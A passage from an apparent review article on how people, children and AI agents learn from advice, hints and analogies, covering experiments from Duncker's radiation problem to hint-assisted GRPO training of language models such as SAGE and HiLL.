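| Learner | Gain from a person's message | Gain from the model's message |
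|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.04 | 0.088 |

All four gains over playing without advice were statistically significant. People did slightly better with the model's messages than with other people's, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The model clearly did better with messages written by the model than with people's, which is unsurprising because the same language model, with the same prompt, wrote and interpreted them.

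Advice helped most in games whose rules were hard to discover, such as *relational*, and least in games that depended on quick reactions, such as *aliens* and *missileCommand*. Colas and colleagues list *portals* both among the games where advice helped most and among those where people improved little, perhaps because it has hidden dangers and also requires fast movement.

Players changed the behaviour that their messages addressed. In four of the games, people and models with a warning about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. In *relational*, players who knew that they could make tools found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. The study had no control group with a message about the wrong game, but having something to read would hardly explain why players found the particular combinations they had read about. Messages with these details may also have been better in other ways,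 so the percentages could overstate the effect of a single warning.

The messages that helped people also tended to help the model, but the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.24. The model had trouble using people's analogies, general strategies and expressions of feeling. In another test, the model wrote messages based on games that people had played, and other copies of the model learned more from these than from the people's own messages. Colas and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in how people communicate rather than in what they know. This doesn't quite follow, because the model may have inferred rules from those games that the players had missed.

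A plain language-model agent did not improve significantly with human advice. It solved even the first level in only three of the ten games. This agent used the same model as the main agent, Llama 3.1, kept notes and reasoned in writing before each move. Being able to read the advice was therefore not enough to benefit from it. According to Colas and colleagues, the agent struggled to infer rules and to make and carry out multi-step plans. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what current language models could do with the same advice.

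### Ten players with two lives each

Colas and colleagues tested whether knowledge can build up through messages by running chains of ten copies of the model. Each copy played with two lives, then wrote a message for the next. In eight of the ten games, later players scored between 0.44 and 0.57 higher than the first. In the other two, the first player had already mastered the game.

The chains do much better than a single player with two lives, but a chain of ten players has 20 lives in total, and a single copy could solve all ten games within ten lives. The chains therefore show that messages can preserve progress, but not that a series of learners does better than one learner with the same total experience.

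In *relational* and *plaqueAttack*, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One wrong push in *relational* can make a level impossible to complete, so a player who knows the rules may still lose both lives. In *plaqueAttack*, a player can survive by destroying the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. A message describes only one of these strategies, so its reader may never try the other.

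The messages also leave out the model's uncertainty. The model writes from its single most probable set of rules, so a rule it has barely settled on can sound as certain as one it has tested many times, and the next player can't tell which claims need checking.

Colas and colleagues suggest that choosing among teachers, or combining several, could prevent some of these setbacks. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied how people make a similar choice when they learn by watching instead of reading. In their game, several wizards look alike but only one has the amulet that opens a barrier. At each step, the participant either moves or watches another player take a step. Their model watches only if the expected cost of watching and then acting is lower than the cost of acting now.

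For example, suppose searching alone would take 12 steps. Watching for three steps will reduce this to five if the other player is heading for the right wizard, and won't help otherwise. If the chance of the first case is 0.5, watching and then searching takes 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 steps on average, so watching is just worthwhile. At 0.4, the average is 12.2, so the participant should search alone. In four experiments, the correlation between this model's predictions and how long people watched was between 0.90 and 0.95. A version that didn't count the steps spent watching watched for too long. People therefore seem to consult others selectively, although the experiments didn't involve verbal advice.

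### Why a false warning persists

About 11% of the human messages in Colas and colleagues' experiment contained errors. In *avoidGeorge*, one message warned that green squares were dangerous, when they were harmless. In their first three attempts, the one person and the one model player who read it avoided green completely, while other players touched it about five times. Two players are too few to show how often this happens, but the model's formulas explain why it would happen.

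In the example above, the warning raised the probability that yellow is deadly to 0.69. As long as the player avoids yellow, P(E | T) is the same whether or not yellow is deadly, so the probability stays at 0.69 no matter how many attempts the player makes.

The model assigns exploration value to experiments on which its 20 candidates disagree. If touching yellow is fatal in 14 of them and has no effect in the other six, testing it has an exploration value of 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. But the model plans its moves with only the most probable set of rules, in which touching yellow is always fatal, so in effect it treats a probability of 0.69 as certainty. Its planner subtracts 100 points for losing and gives at most 1 point for progress towards a chosen goal, so the model avoids yellow.

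Avoiding yellow may still be the right decision. Testing a yellow square loses one life with probability 0.69, so it is worthwhile only if finding yellow harmless (probability 0.31) would save more than 0.69 / 0.31 ≈ 2.2 lives later. Wrongly avoiding yellow does no harm if the yellow squares lie in a corner that the player never needs to visit, but it may do a lot if they block the only short route to the exit. In that case, a player with many lives left should try one.

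### What a teacher leaves out

True advice can also discourage exploration. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschool children a toy made of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed mirror image. In the first group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. In the second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten something. In the third, she made it squeak as if by accident, and in the fourth, she only showed the toy. Each child then played with it alone.

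| What the adult did | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak "by accident" | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Only showed the toy | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The taught children explored and discovered less, although the adult had told them nothing false. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would demonstrate everything interesting about it, so if she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. The interruption weakens this inference because she might have been about to show more.

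Suppose a child thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the toy has a second function, and that a teacher would show it 80% of the time if it existed. If the teacher doesn't show it, the probability falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08. If the teacher breaks off before she could have shown it, the probability stays at 0.3. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after seeing an adult taught. This fits the explanation, since a teacher may skip things another adult already knows but would show them to a child.

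Colas and colleagues' model makes a similar inference. The prompt for P(L | T) includes instructions to mention all important interactions and list everything that can kill, so if a message warns only about yellow, sets of rules with a second deadly colour become less probable. This works for messages that the model wrote under the same prompt. But people often left out important discoveries in *plaqueAttack*, which was one of the games in which the model learned poorly from people's messages. The assumption that writers leave out nothing important may be part of the reason.

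Teaching doesn't always narrow exploration. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated the comparison with 148 preschoolers and added groups who found one function of a toy themselves. When the adult then said, "This is how this toy can be played with!", these children went on to try 5.75 kinds of action on average, compared with 4.44 for children who heard the same words after a demonstration. Both groups spent about half their time on the function the adult had pointed out, so the comment directed attention in both cases but narrowed exploration only after a demonstration. The researchers replaced children who couldn't or wouldn't find a function on their own, which may have left more curious children in the exploring groups. Differences in how many other functions the children found weren't significant after correction for multiple tests.

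### Following bad advice despite the evidence

People can be slow to abandon a false recommendation, even though following it produces evidence against it. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, analysed data from 103 people who learned by trial and error which symbol in each of three pairs paid off more often. Before starting, they read that one symbol had "the best chance of being correct", but its partner was actually better. Over 240 trials, people continued to favour the recommended symbol despite feedback that contradicted the advice.

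Tardiff and colleagues compared several explanations by fitting them to each person's choices. The best one overall assumes that people learn the symbols' values normally but add a fixed bonus, ρ, to the recommended symbol's value when they choose. If someone has learned from experience that the recommended symbol is worth 0.3 and its partner 0.7, a bonus of 0.5 raises the recommended symbol to 0.8, so they still tend to choose it. Unlike the robot soccer players of Kuhlmann and colleagues, people in this model never learn to cancel the bonus when the advice is bad.

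Other research suggests that the bias is in learning itself. According to *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), earlier studies suggest that instructions change how people process outcomes, for example by making them give more weight to successes with the recommended option than to failures. If bad advice affects only choices, withdrawing it should let people act on values they have already learned correctly. But if it distorts learning, the wrong values remain after the advice is withdrawn, and people need new experience to correct them.

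People may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its content. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (2024) distinguishes between people who follow advice because their own experience leads them to agree with it, because they trust an adviser who has been right before, and because they see value in following advice generally. Colas and colleagues' model does not estimate how reliable a writer is, though they acknowledge that such models will need to.

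Learners can also hold on to a false rule by blaming failures on something else. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, analysed how 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five coloured boxes with 13 keys. The children had been told that each key opens the box of its own colour, but this was true only of the red one. The number on the key actually had to match the number of shapes on the box. Within five minutes, 66% of the children opened every box, but only 15% went on to apply the true rule to new boxes, so opening the boxes was poor evidence that a child had understood the rule.

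The children often tried the same key again after it had failed. Qin and colleagues explain this with a model parameter for how reliable a child thinks the keys are. Suppose a child is 90% sure of the colour rule and thinks that the right key works 60% of the time. The key would then fail 40% of the time if the rule is true, and every time if it is false. The child is still 78% sure of the rule after one failure, 59% after two and 37% after three. A child who thought the keys were perfectly reliable would give up the rule after one failure. To match the children's behaviour, the model needed both this doubt about the evidence and a way to invent new rules during the task.

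The researchers also gave the false rule to language models, which wrote their hypotheses as short programs. GPT-5.2 started with colour matching and could reach the true rule while keeping only one hypothesis at a time. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't find the true rule, even with a full description of the boxes. Like the children, the models sometimes opened all the boxes without finding the rule.

### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

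A speaker who wants to help must also choose between telling the learner what to do and giving it a fact about the task. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled this choice with a guide who advises a mushroom picker. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three patterns, and each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. The guide can see the first patch, where three kinds grow, but not the patches the picker will visit later.

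An instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", names a mushroom, while a description, such as "blue is worth −2", gives the value of one feature. In the simplest version of the model, a picker given an instruction takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise chooses at random. A picker given a description estimates the value of each mushroom from what it has learned about that feature.

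The guide chooses what to say by its average benefit over H patches, which Sumers and colleagues call the horizon:

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the expected reward in the first patch, and U_future is the average expected reward in a later one. In a made-up example, an instruction yields 2 points in the first patch and 0.2 in each later one, while a description yields 1.5 and then 0.8. The instruction is better if there is only one patch, but the description averages slightly more over two patches (1.15 points per patch against 1.10) and clearly more over four (0.98 against 0.65). The instruction helps little in later patches because any given kind of mushroom grows in only a third of the possible patches, whereas knowing the value of blue is useful in any patch with blue mushrooms.

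Simulations over all 84 possible first patches gave the same pattern. With a single patch, instructions led to the highest possible average reward, 1.75 points. Descriptions did nearly as well, because one feature is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms. At longer horizons, descriptions did better than instructions. The initial advantage of instructions grows when a patch contains more kinds of mushroom.

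Sumers and colleagues then asked 99 people to act as guides. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. All but three people used both, and they generally preferred instructions for one patch and descriptions for more. Unlike the model, they chose true descriptions where the tourist would have earned more from an exaggeration, such as a claim that spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1.

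A learner can also work out what a speaker's choice of words implies. The researchers tested a simulated listener that infers which values and which horizon would have led the guide to give a piece of advice, much as Colas and colleagues' model infers which rules would have led a player to write a message. When the listener receives an instruction, it concludes that the guide was probably thinking of the present patch, so it generalises cautiously. With the advice people had given, it earned 0.94 points per later patch, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the words literally.

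Advice also helped agents miss fewer points while learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, an agent with no advice earned 12.14 points fewer than it could have. An agent that took the advice literally fell short by 10.23 points, and one that inferred the guide's horizon fell short by 9.55. Most of the improvement therefore came from the literal advice, and the rest came from reasoning about the guide.

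These listeners were simulations that already knew what every word meant, and their choices didn't affect which patch came next. In the yellow-square game, a learner may need several correct moves in a row, and it can know which squares are dangerous without knowing how to get past them, so an instruction might stay useful for longer than the model predicts. The advantage of descriptions also depends on whether they are true. A false instruction can misdirect the picker only where the named mushroom grows, while a false statement about blue affects its estimates for three of the nine kinds in every later patch.

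## Experiments with analogies between tasks

An analogy can convey several facts in one sentence, whereas a description such as "blue is worth −2" conveys only one. A player who reads that the yellow-square game is like crossing a road can infer that yellow squares are deadly, that gaps will open between them and that the goal is on the far side. None of this is in the message, so the analogy only helps a learner that already knows about roads and carries over the right part of that knowledge.

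### Relations and appearances

*Structure‐Mapping* (1983), by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, proposes a theory of what people carry over from a familiar domain to a new one. It treats both as systems of objects, attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to a single object ("the car is red"), while a relation connects several ("the car hits the pedestrian"). In an analogy, people match relations and ignore most attributes. A yellow square corresponds to a car because hitting it kills the player, even though the square has no wheels or driver.

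Most relations that involve roads are useless in the game. For example, the fact that drivers pay tax doesn't apply to the yellow squares. Gentner's theory predicts that people will prefer relations that belong to a larger system, connected by higher-order relations such as cause. For example, cars keep moving, which causes gaps to open, which allows a pedestrian to cross. These facts carry over to the game together, but road tax is not part of this causal chain. Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that researchers now generally agree that people align similar relations and match objects by their roles in those relations.

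Suppose the message is "yellow squares are like coins" instead. Coins are also small and yellow, but a player used to collecting them would steer into the squares and die. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) call this kind of comparison a surface or "mere appearance" match, and give the example "The road is a silvery ribbon". Like some of Pavlovitch's poetic descriptions of digits, this example may capture how something looks, but it gives no reason to expect a road to behave like a ribbon.

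### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on analogy use a medical puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would have no effect on the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

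Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story about a general before asking them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army and sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays, the fortress to the tumour and the roads to paths through the body. The match isn't perfect, because the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. But neither problem can be solved by a full-strength attack along one path.

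Some people also received a hint that a story they had read might help, but it didn't explain how the parts corresponded. The table combines three of the experiments and counts incomplete versions of the solution.

| What people had | Number of people | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story available to reread, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Story memorised along with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
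| Story memorised along with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Story memorised alone, before a hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same people, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The third and fourth groups remembered the story equally well, recalling on average 34 and 32 of its 43 parts, so the hint explains the difference between their results. Of the 15 people who got no hint, 12 said they had not thought of using the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one person really solved the problem by analogy.

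Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) use the hint to separate noticing that the story is relevant from applying it. Before the hint, a person has to do both, while afterwards they only have to apply the story. Of the 17 people who memorised the story alone, 13 eventually found the solution, but six of them needed the hint. Nearly half of those who could use the analogy therefore had it in memory but didn't notice that it applied. Pedone (2001) gives similar typical rates: about 10% with no story, 30% with the story, and a further 50% after a hint. A replication in Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that a hint significantly improved performance.

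An extra attempt at the problem doesn't explain the improvement. Gick and Holyoak had ten people try the problem, memorise an irrelevant story about twins and then try again, first without a hint and then with one. One person solved it before reading the story and nobody did afterwards. The group is small, but it is a useful control because these people had the same encouragement to use a story, and only the story's content differed.

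People probably miss the analogy because a tumour doesn't remind them of a fortress. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports that people seem to be reminded of past situations mostly by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings. The similarities that bring a case to mind can therefore differ from those that make it a sound guide. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) set out to measure the two separately in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*.

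Needham and Begg (1991) describe earlier experiments in which people rarely applied a story's principle to the radiation problem spontaneously, even when the experimenter had told them the principle. Reading two analogous stories helped in one experiment but not in another, where a different experimenter presented the problem in a different ink and typeface. In a third, reading three stories helped only if people made specific comparisons between them.

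An agent told "This game is like crossing a road" doesn't have to find the analogy itself, so its success rate should be compared with that of people who were given a hint. An agent that has to search its own memory for a useful analogy faces the harder problem that Bar-Hillel raised about the Advice Taker.

### Sound and false analogies

Even when two problems have the same solution, an analogy between them works better if the problems also match closely. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version of the story, in which the general has to stage a parade that the whole country can see. He again sends small groups down different roads, but he has no fortress to capture and no mines to avoid. With a hint, 49% of people solved the radiation problem after this version, compared with 76% after the original. Independent readers had rated the two stories about equally likely to suggest the solution.

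A good analogy can also narrow people's thinking, much as a demonstration narrowed what children tried with a toy. People who had read about the attack proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for people who had read no story. Only 2% of those who had read about the attack suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who had read no story. This narrowing did little harm here because the analogy led to the best-known answer, but it would have done more harm if the analogy had been wrong.

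In another experiment, people had to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the doctor's. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 later suggested giving the patient rays over a period of time, compared with 3 of the other 21. The treatment fails because weak rays sent at different times can't build up, whereas soldiers who arrive separately can gather outside the fortress. Unlike the analogy about coins, this one rests on a real relation, but the relation doesn't have the same consequences for rays. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including those people later rejected, so some of the ten may have recognised the flaw.

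### From keeping the ball to scoring a goal

A person can notice an analogy between two tasks and map one onto the other for a machine. Torrey, Walker and colleagues tried this with two simulated soccer games in *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task* (2005). One was KeepAway, the game in which Kuhlmann and colleagues advised keepers on when to hold the ball and when to pass. In the other, BreakAway, attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalie and sometimes other defenders. Random shots rarely go in, so an untrained attacker seldom receives the reward for a goal.

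An attacker can't simply use the values that a keeper has learned. A keeper earns 1 point for every time step its team keeps the ball, while an attacker earns 2 for a goal, 0 for a failed shot and −1 if the game ends in any other way. Torrey and colleagues therefore transferred preferences between actions instead, in five steps:

1. Agents learn KeepAway, which produces a formula for the value of each action. Each formula is a weighted sum of features such as distances and angles between players.
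2. A person lists which actions and features of BreakAway correspond to those of KeepAway. For example, "hold the ball" becomes "move ahead". A feature with no counterpart gets a constant value.
3. A program puts the BreakAway features into the KeepAway formulas.
4. Wherever one old action would beat all the others by at least 1 point, the program advises the attacker to prefer the corresponding new action.
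5. The attacker learns from its own games, with a penalty for learning values that contradict the advice. The penalty shrinks as it plays.

The most inventive part of the mapping relates shooting, which keepers never do, to passing. The attacker treats the left side of the goal as a teammate and the goalie as an opponent who might intercept the pass, so a good shot corresponds to a good pass. A second mapping does the same for the right side. Like a teammate, the goal is a target that the ball has to reach without an opponent getting in the way.

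Suppose the KeepAway formulas give holding a value of 8 and passing a value of 4 plus 0.1 for every degree between the teammate and the nearest opponent. In BreakAway, the program treats a shot at the left side of the goal as a pass. If there are 60 degrees between that side and the goalie, the shot is worth 10, which is 2 more than holding, so the advice is to shoot. At 20 degrees the shot is worth only 6, so the advice is to move ahead. At 45 degrees it is worth 8.5, which is too close to 8 for the program to give any advice. The program uses these values only to compare actions, so it doesn't matter that a value of 10 would make no sense in BreakAway, where a goal earns 2.

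Torrey and colleagues averaged ten runs of 10,000 games each. Attackers with the transferred advice did slightly worse than those without it at first, moved ahead after about 2,500 games and finished at a higher level. By then the penalty for contradicting the advice had fallen to about 2% of its original size, so the remaining advantage probably came from what the attackers had learned while the advice was strong.

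The poor start may be due to a mismatch in the analogy. Keepers try to prolong the game, while attackers have to finish it quickly, so a safe pass away from the goal can still waste the attack.

Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, in *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking* (2006), developed a second system that lets a person correct the analogy. It learns general rules from records of old games instead of translating whole formulas. To learn when to pass, it collects examples where a pass was clearly the best choice and reached the teammate, along with examples where passing was clearly a bad choice. It then searches for a rule that separates the two groups. In KeepAway, it learned to pass when an opponent is close, the teammate is fairly far away and nobody is blocking the pass.

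The rule applies to any teammate, so the person only has to say that keepers correspond to attackers and takers to the defender. The person can also explain how the games differ. In the main experiment, these tips were to pass towards the goal, to shoot from close range when the goalie leaves a wide enough angle, and otherwise to move ahead.

The researchers again averaged ten runs, each of 5,000 games. Attackers given only the passing rule were more likely to score than attackers without help for the first 2,500 games (90% confidence). Attackers given both the rule and the tips did better than those without help at nearly every point (95% confidence). Together, the rule and the tips also improved scoring by more than the sum of their separate effects. Keeping possession is more useful to a player who also knows which way to go, so explaining where an analogy fails can make it more useful.

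Both sets of learning curves leave out the practice at KeepAway, so the saving is real only if someone has already trained the keepers or needs them anyway. The mappings were formal lists, not English sentences, so the experiments test whether a machine can use an analogy that someone has already specified.

### What a wrong mapping might do

Torrey and colleagues expected their first system to cope with an imperfect mapping, but left the effect of mapping errors to future work. In the 2006 experiments they instead kept the mapping and reversed the tips, advising attackers to pass backwards, shoot from far away at a narrow angle, and keep moving when close to the goal. On their own, the reversed tips reduced scoring at first, but the attackers soon learned to ignore them and recovered completely. When combined with the passing rule, the reversed tips reduced the benefit of transfer, but the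 attackers still did no worse than those with no advice.

A wrong mapping would probably cause more widespread damage. If the person matched "hold the ball" with "move away from the goal", the attacker would be advised to retreat in every situation where a keeper should hold. A mistake about which player is the opponent would affect every rule that mentions an opponent. The attacker could plausibly recover, since the advice would still be a set of preferences it could unlearn, but the results with reversed tips don't show how long that would take.

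### Analogies and literal messages

People also use analogies without spelling them out, as in the message "orange is like terminator" from Colas and colleagues' video-game study. The researchers say that human players readily use such messages, but that their model has more difficulty interpreting them. This is an observation about the style of people's messages, and the researchers didn't run a controlled comparison between an analogy and a literal message containing the same facts.

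The message only compares orange to the Terminator. A reader has to know that the Terminator is a killer machine from a film, then decide whether the writer means that orange chases the player, kills on contact or can't be destroyed. "Orange kills you" directly answers one of the multiple-choice questions that guide Colas and colleagues' model in its search for rules. The analogy may be relevant to several of these questions, but it doesn't explicitly answer any of them.

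A controlled experiment could give players one of these messages, or none:

| Message | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Orange is like terminator" | The analogy |
| "Orange chases you, kills you and can't be destroyed" | The same facts, stated literally |
| "Orange chases and kills" | A literal message as short as the analogy |
| "Orange is like a traffic cone" | A misleading match in colour |
| "Orange is like" an invented character | The form of an analogy without any familiar content |

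The researchers would first need to ask other people what they infer from the analogy, so that the full literal message contained the same facts. If players did best with the full literal message, the analogy's disadvantage would be that it is harder to interpret, since both would convey the same information. If players did better with the analogy than with the short literal message, the analogy would have conveyed more in the same number of words. A good test of this would be whether players wasted shots on orange, because only the analogy and the full message imply that it can't be destroyed.

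A language model could take the same test, with the messages in its prompt. To separate noticing an analogy from applying it, researchers could place a story about an unstoppable pursuer among unrelated stories and vary whether the prompt includes a hint that one of the stories might help. Detecting moderate differences would require larger groups than Colas and colleagues used. An experiment would need about 90 players per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50% at the 5% significance level. It would also need several games and analogies, since a result for one message might only show how well players know one film.

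## Hints and written feedback in the training of language models

In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, a hint succeeded if it helped someone find the cure for the tumour. Researchers who train language models also need practice with a hint to improve the model's weights more than practice without one, so that the model can later solve other problems on its own.

### Why a group of wrong answers produces no learning

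A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems. This makes reinforcement learning simple: the model writes an answer, the program gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same problem:

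1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward R.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (R − R̄) / (s + ε), where R̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

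If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The model therefore learns nothing from its mistakes when every answer is wrong.

So GRPO learns only from mixed groups. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem, a group of G answers is mixed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For groups of eight:

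| Chance of success | All wrong | All right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 0% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

At a success chance of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no right answer. If a hint raises the chance to 30%, that share falls to about 6%, and nearly every group produces an update. A hint can therefore let the model start learning from a problem from which it would otherwise learn almost nothing. A hint can also be too strong, as the last row shows, because a learner that nearly always succeeds has few failures to compare its successes with.

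Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training problems GRPO wastes in this way for three small models (3 to 7 billion parameters). With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B never produced a right answer to 40.2% of its training problems, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained extensively in mathematics. The same hints should therefore help Llama more than Qwen3.

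### Hints that the learner writes for itself

In SAGE, a method by Liao and colleagues, the language model first attempts a problem eight times without a hint. If every attempt fails, the program shows it a reference solution and prompts it to write a short plan as a hint. The program then removes the solution, and the model makes eight more attempts with the plan in its prompt. If these also fail, the model writes a more informative hint, up to a third level. At the final test, it gets only the problem.

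In SAGE, the learner writes the hints, but their content comes from reference solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the method needs problems with existing solutions.

The formula for mixed groups explains two features of the design. First, the learner writes new hints throughout training, because a hint works best when it brings the chance of success to about 50%, and the hint that does this changes as the learner improves. Second, all eight attempts use the same hint. If one hint gives a 10% chance of success and another gives 90%, the average is 50%, but each hint produces a mixed group only 57% of the time, compared with 99% for a single hint that gives 50%.

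The clearest test of SAGE used about 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved in earlier training. The learner made 32 attempts at each problem, four times as many as before. With hints, its accuracy on separate test problems improved steadily. Without hints, accuracy improved slightly and then declined despite the extra attempts, which Liao and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the few problems it could solve. Hints written during training also beat a set of ten hints per problem that the model had written beforehand, by 2.0 percentage points.

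### Measuring reliance on a hint

SAGE trains the learner to answer correctly when it sees the problem and the hint together. Any improvement on problems without hints has to come indirectly, through the weights used in both cases. Liao and colleagues tried a more direct method, in which the learner wrote answers with the hint but training raised the probability of those answers given the problem alone. This method reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for SAGE. They attribute the lower accuracy to less stable training, because the answers came from a different distribution from the one being updated.

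*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents HiLL, a method that trains a second model to write hints and aims to select those whose benefit carries over. After the learner fails a problem eight times, the hint-writer receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The learner makes eight attempts with each valid hint. The best hint and its answers replace the failed group in the learner's training. The hint-writer learns by GRPO from the scores of its four hints.

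A hint's score depends partly on how likely it is to produce a mixed group and partly on what Xia and colleagues call hint reliance. For a right answer, this is

ρ = log P(answer | problem and hint) − log P(answer | problem)

If a hint makes a solution ten times as probable, for example, ρ is log 10, or about 2.3. Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

where p_h is the chance of success with the hint, p is the chance without it, and ρ is the average over right answers. If the learner succeeds 30% of the time with the hint and ρ is 2.3, it must succeed at least 3% of the time without the hint.

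This bound gives less support for transfer than it first appears to. Both chances of success describe the same learner before it trains on the hinted answers, so the bound doesn't predict how much that training will help. It also implies that a hint can't greatly raise the chance of solving a very hard problem and still have very low reliance. For example, a hint that raises the chance from 1% to 30% has a reliance of at least log 30, or about 3.4.

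In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the number of tokens in the answer to get ρ, then multiply the hint's score by e^(−ρ/0.3). With a 500-token answer and a reliance of 0.01 per token, the hint would keep 97% of its score. But the total reliance would be 5, so the bound would guarantee only 0.7% of the hinted success rate. The evidence for HiLL therefore has to come from its test results.

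The penalty changed the hint for a problem that asks for the path of a point where two moving lines cross. Without the penalty, the hint-writer produced 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations, and the learner succeeded in about three of eight attempts. With the penalty, it wrote 18 words suggesting that the learner express the crossing point in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and the learner succeeded in about one of eight. The second hint leaves more of the work to the learner and would also apply to similar problems.

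In the other, less encouraging example, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and the short hint mentions a triangle and "a result just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint nearly gives away the answer, although the rules disqualify hints that do so. The number would not help with any other trapezoid.

### Scores without hints, and training time

Both teams trained their learners on the same 15,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy without hints on six sets of test problems, and training time for Qwen2.5-7B as a multiple of GRPO's.

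| Method | Author of the help | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 17.8% | 37.8% | – |
| GRPO | none | 21.9% | 41.1% | 1.0 |
| LUFFY | DeepSeek-R1 (full solutions) | 14.7% | 41.7% | 1.2 |
| Scaf-GRPO | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| SAGE-LIGHT | the learner | 23.0% | 41.9% | 1.2 |
| SAGE | the learner | 23.9% | 42.3% | 2.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | a trained model | 23.7% | 42.7% | – |
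| HiLL | a trained model | 24.6% | 44.2% | 2.6 |

Ordinary GRPO provides most of the improvement, and the best hints add about 3 percentage points. No person wrote the hints. SAGE scored 2.0 points higher than GRPO on Llama, 1.2 higher on Qwen2.5 and 1.3 higher on Qwen3-4B, where the score rose from 68.7% to 70.0%.

The Qwen3 result is fragile. SAGE beat GRPO by 7.1 points on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 problems, but did worse on three of the other five tests. Liao and colleagues also chose from checkpoints taken every 50 steps, reporting the one with the best average on these same tests. This favours every method, but it makes differences of about a point harder to trust.

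Xia and colleagues copied the results for all the other methods from Liao and colleagues' paper, so the most reliable comparison is between their own two versions of HiLL, with and without the reliance penalty. The penalty added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Without it, HiLL scored about the same as SAGE, which suggests that training a separate hint-writer helped little unless the hint-writer learned to write hints with low reliance.

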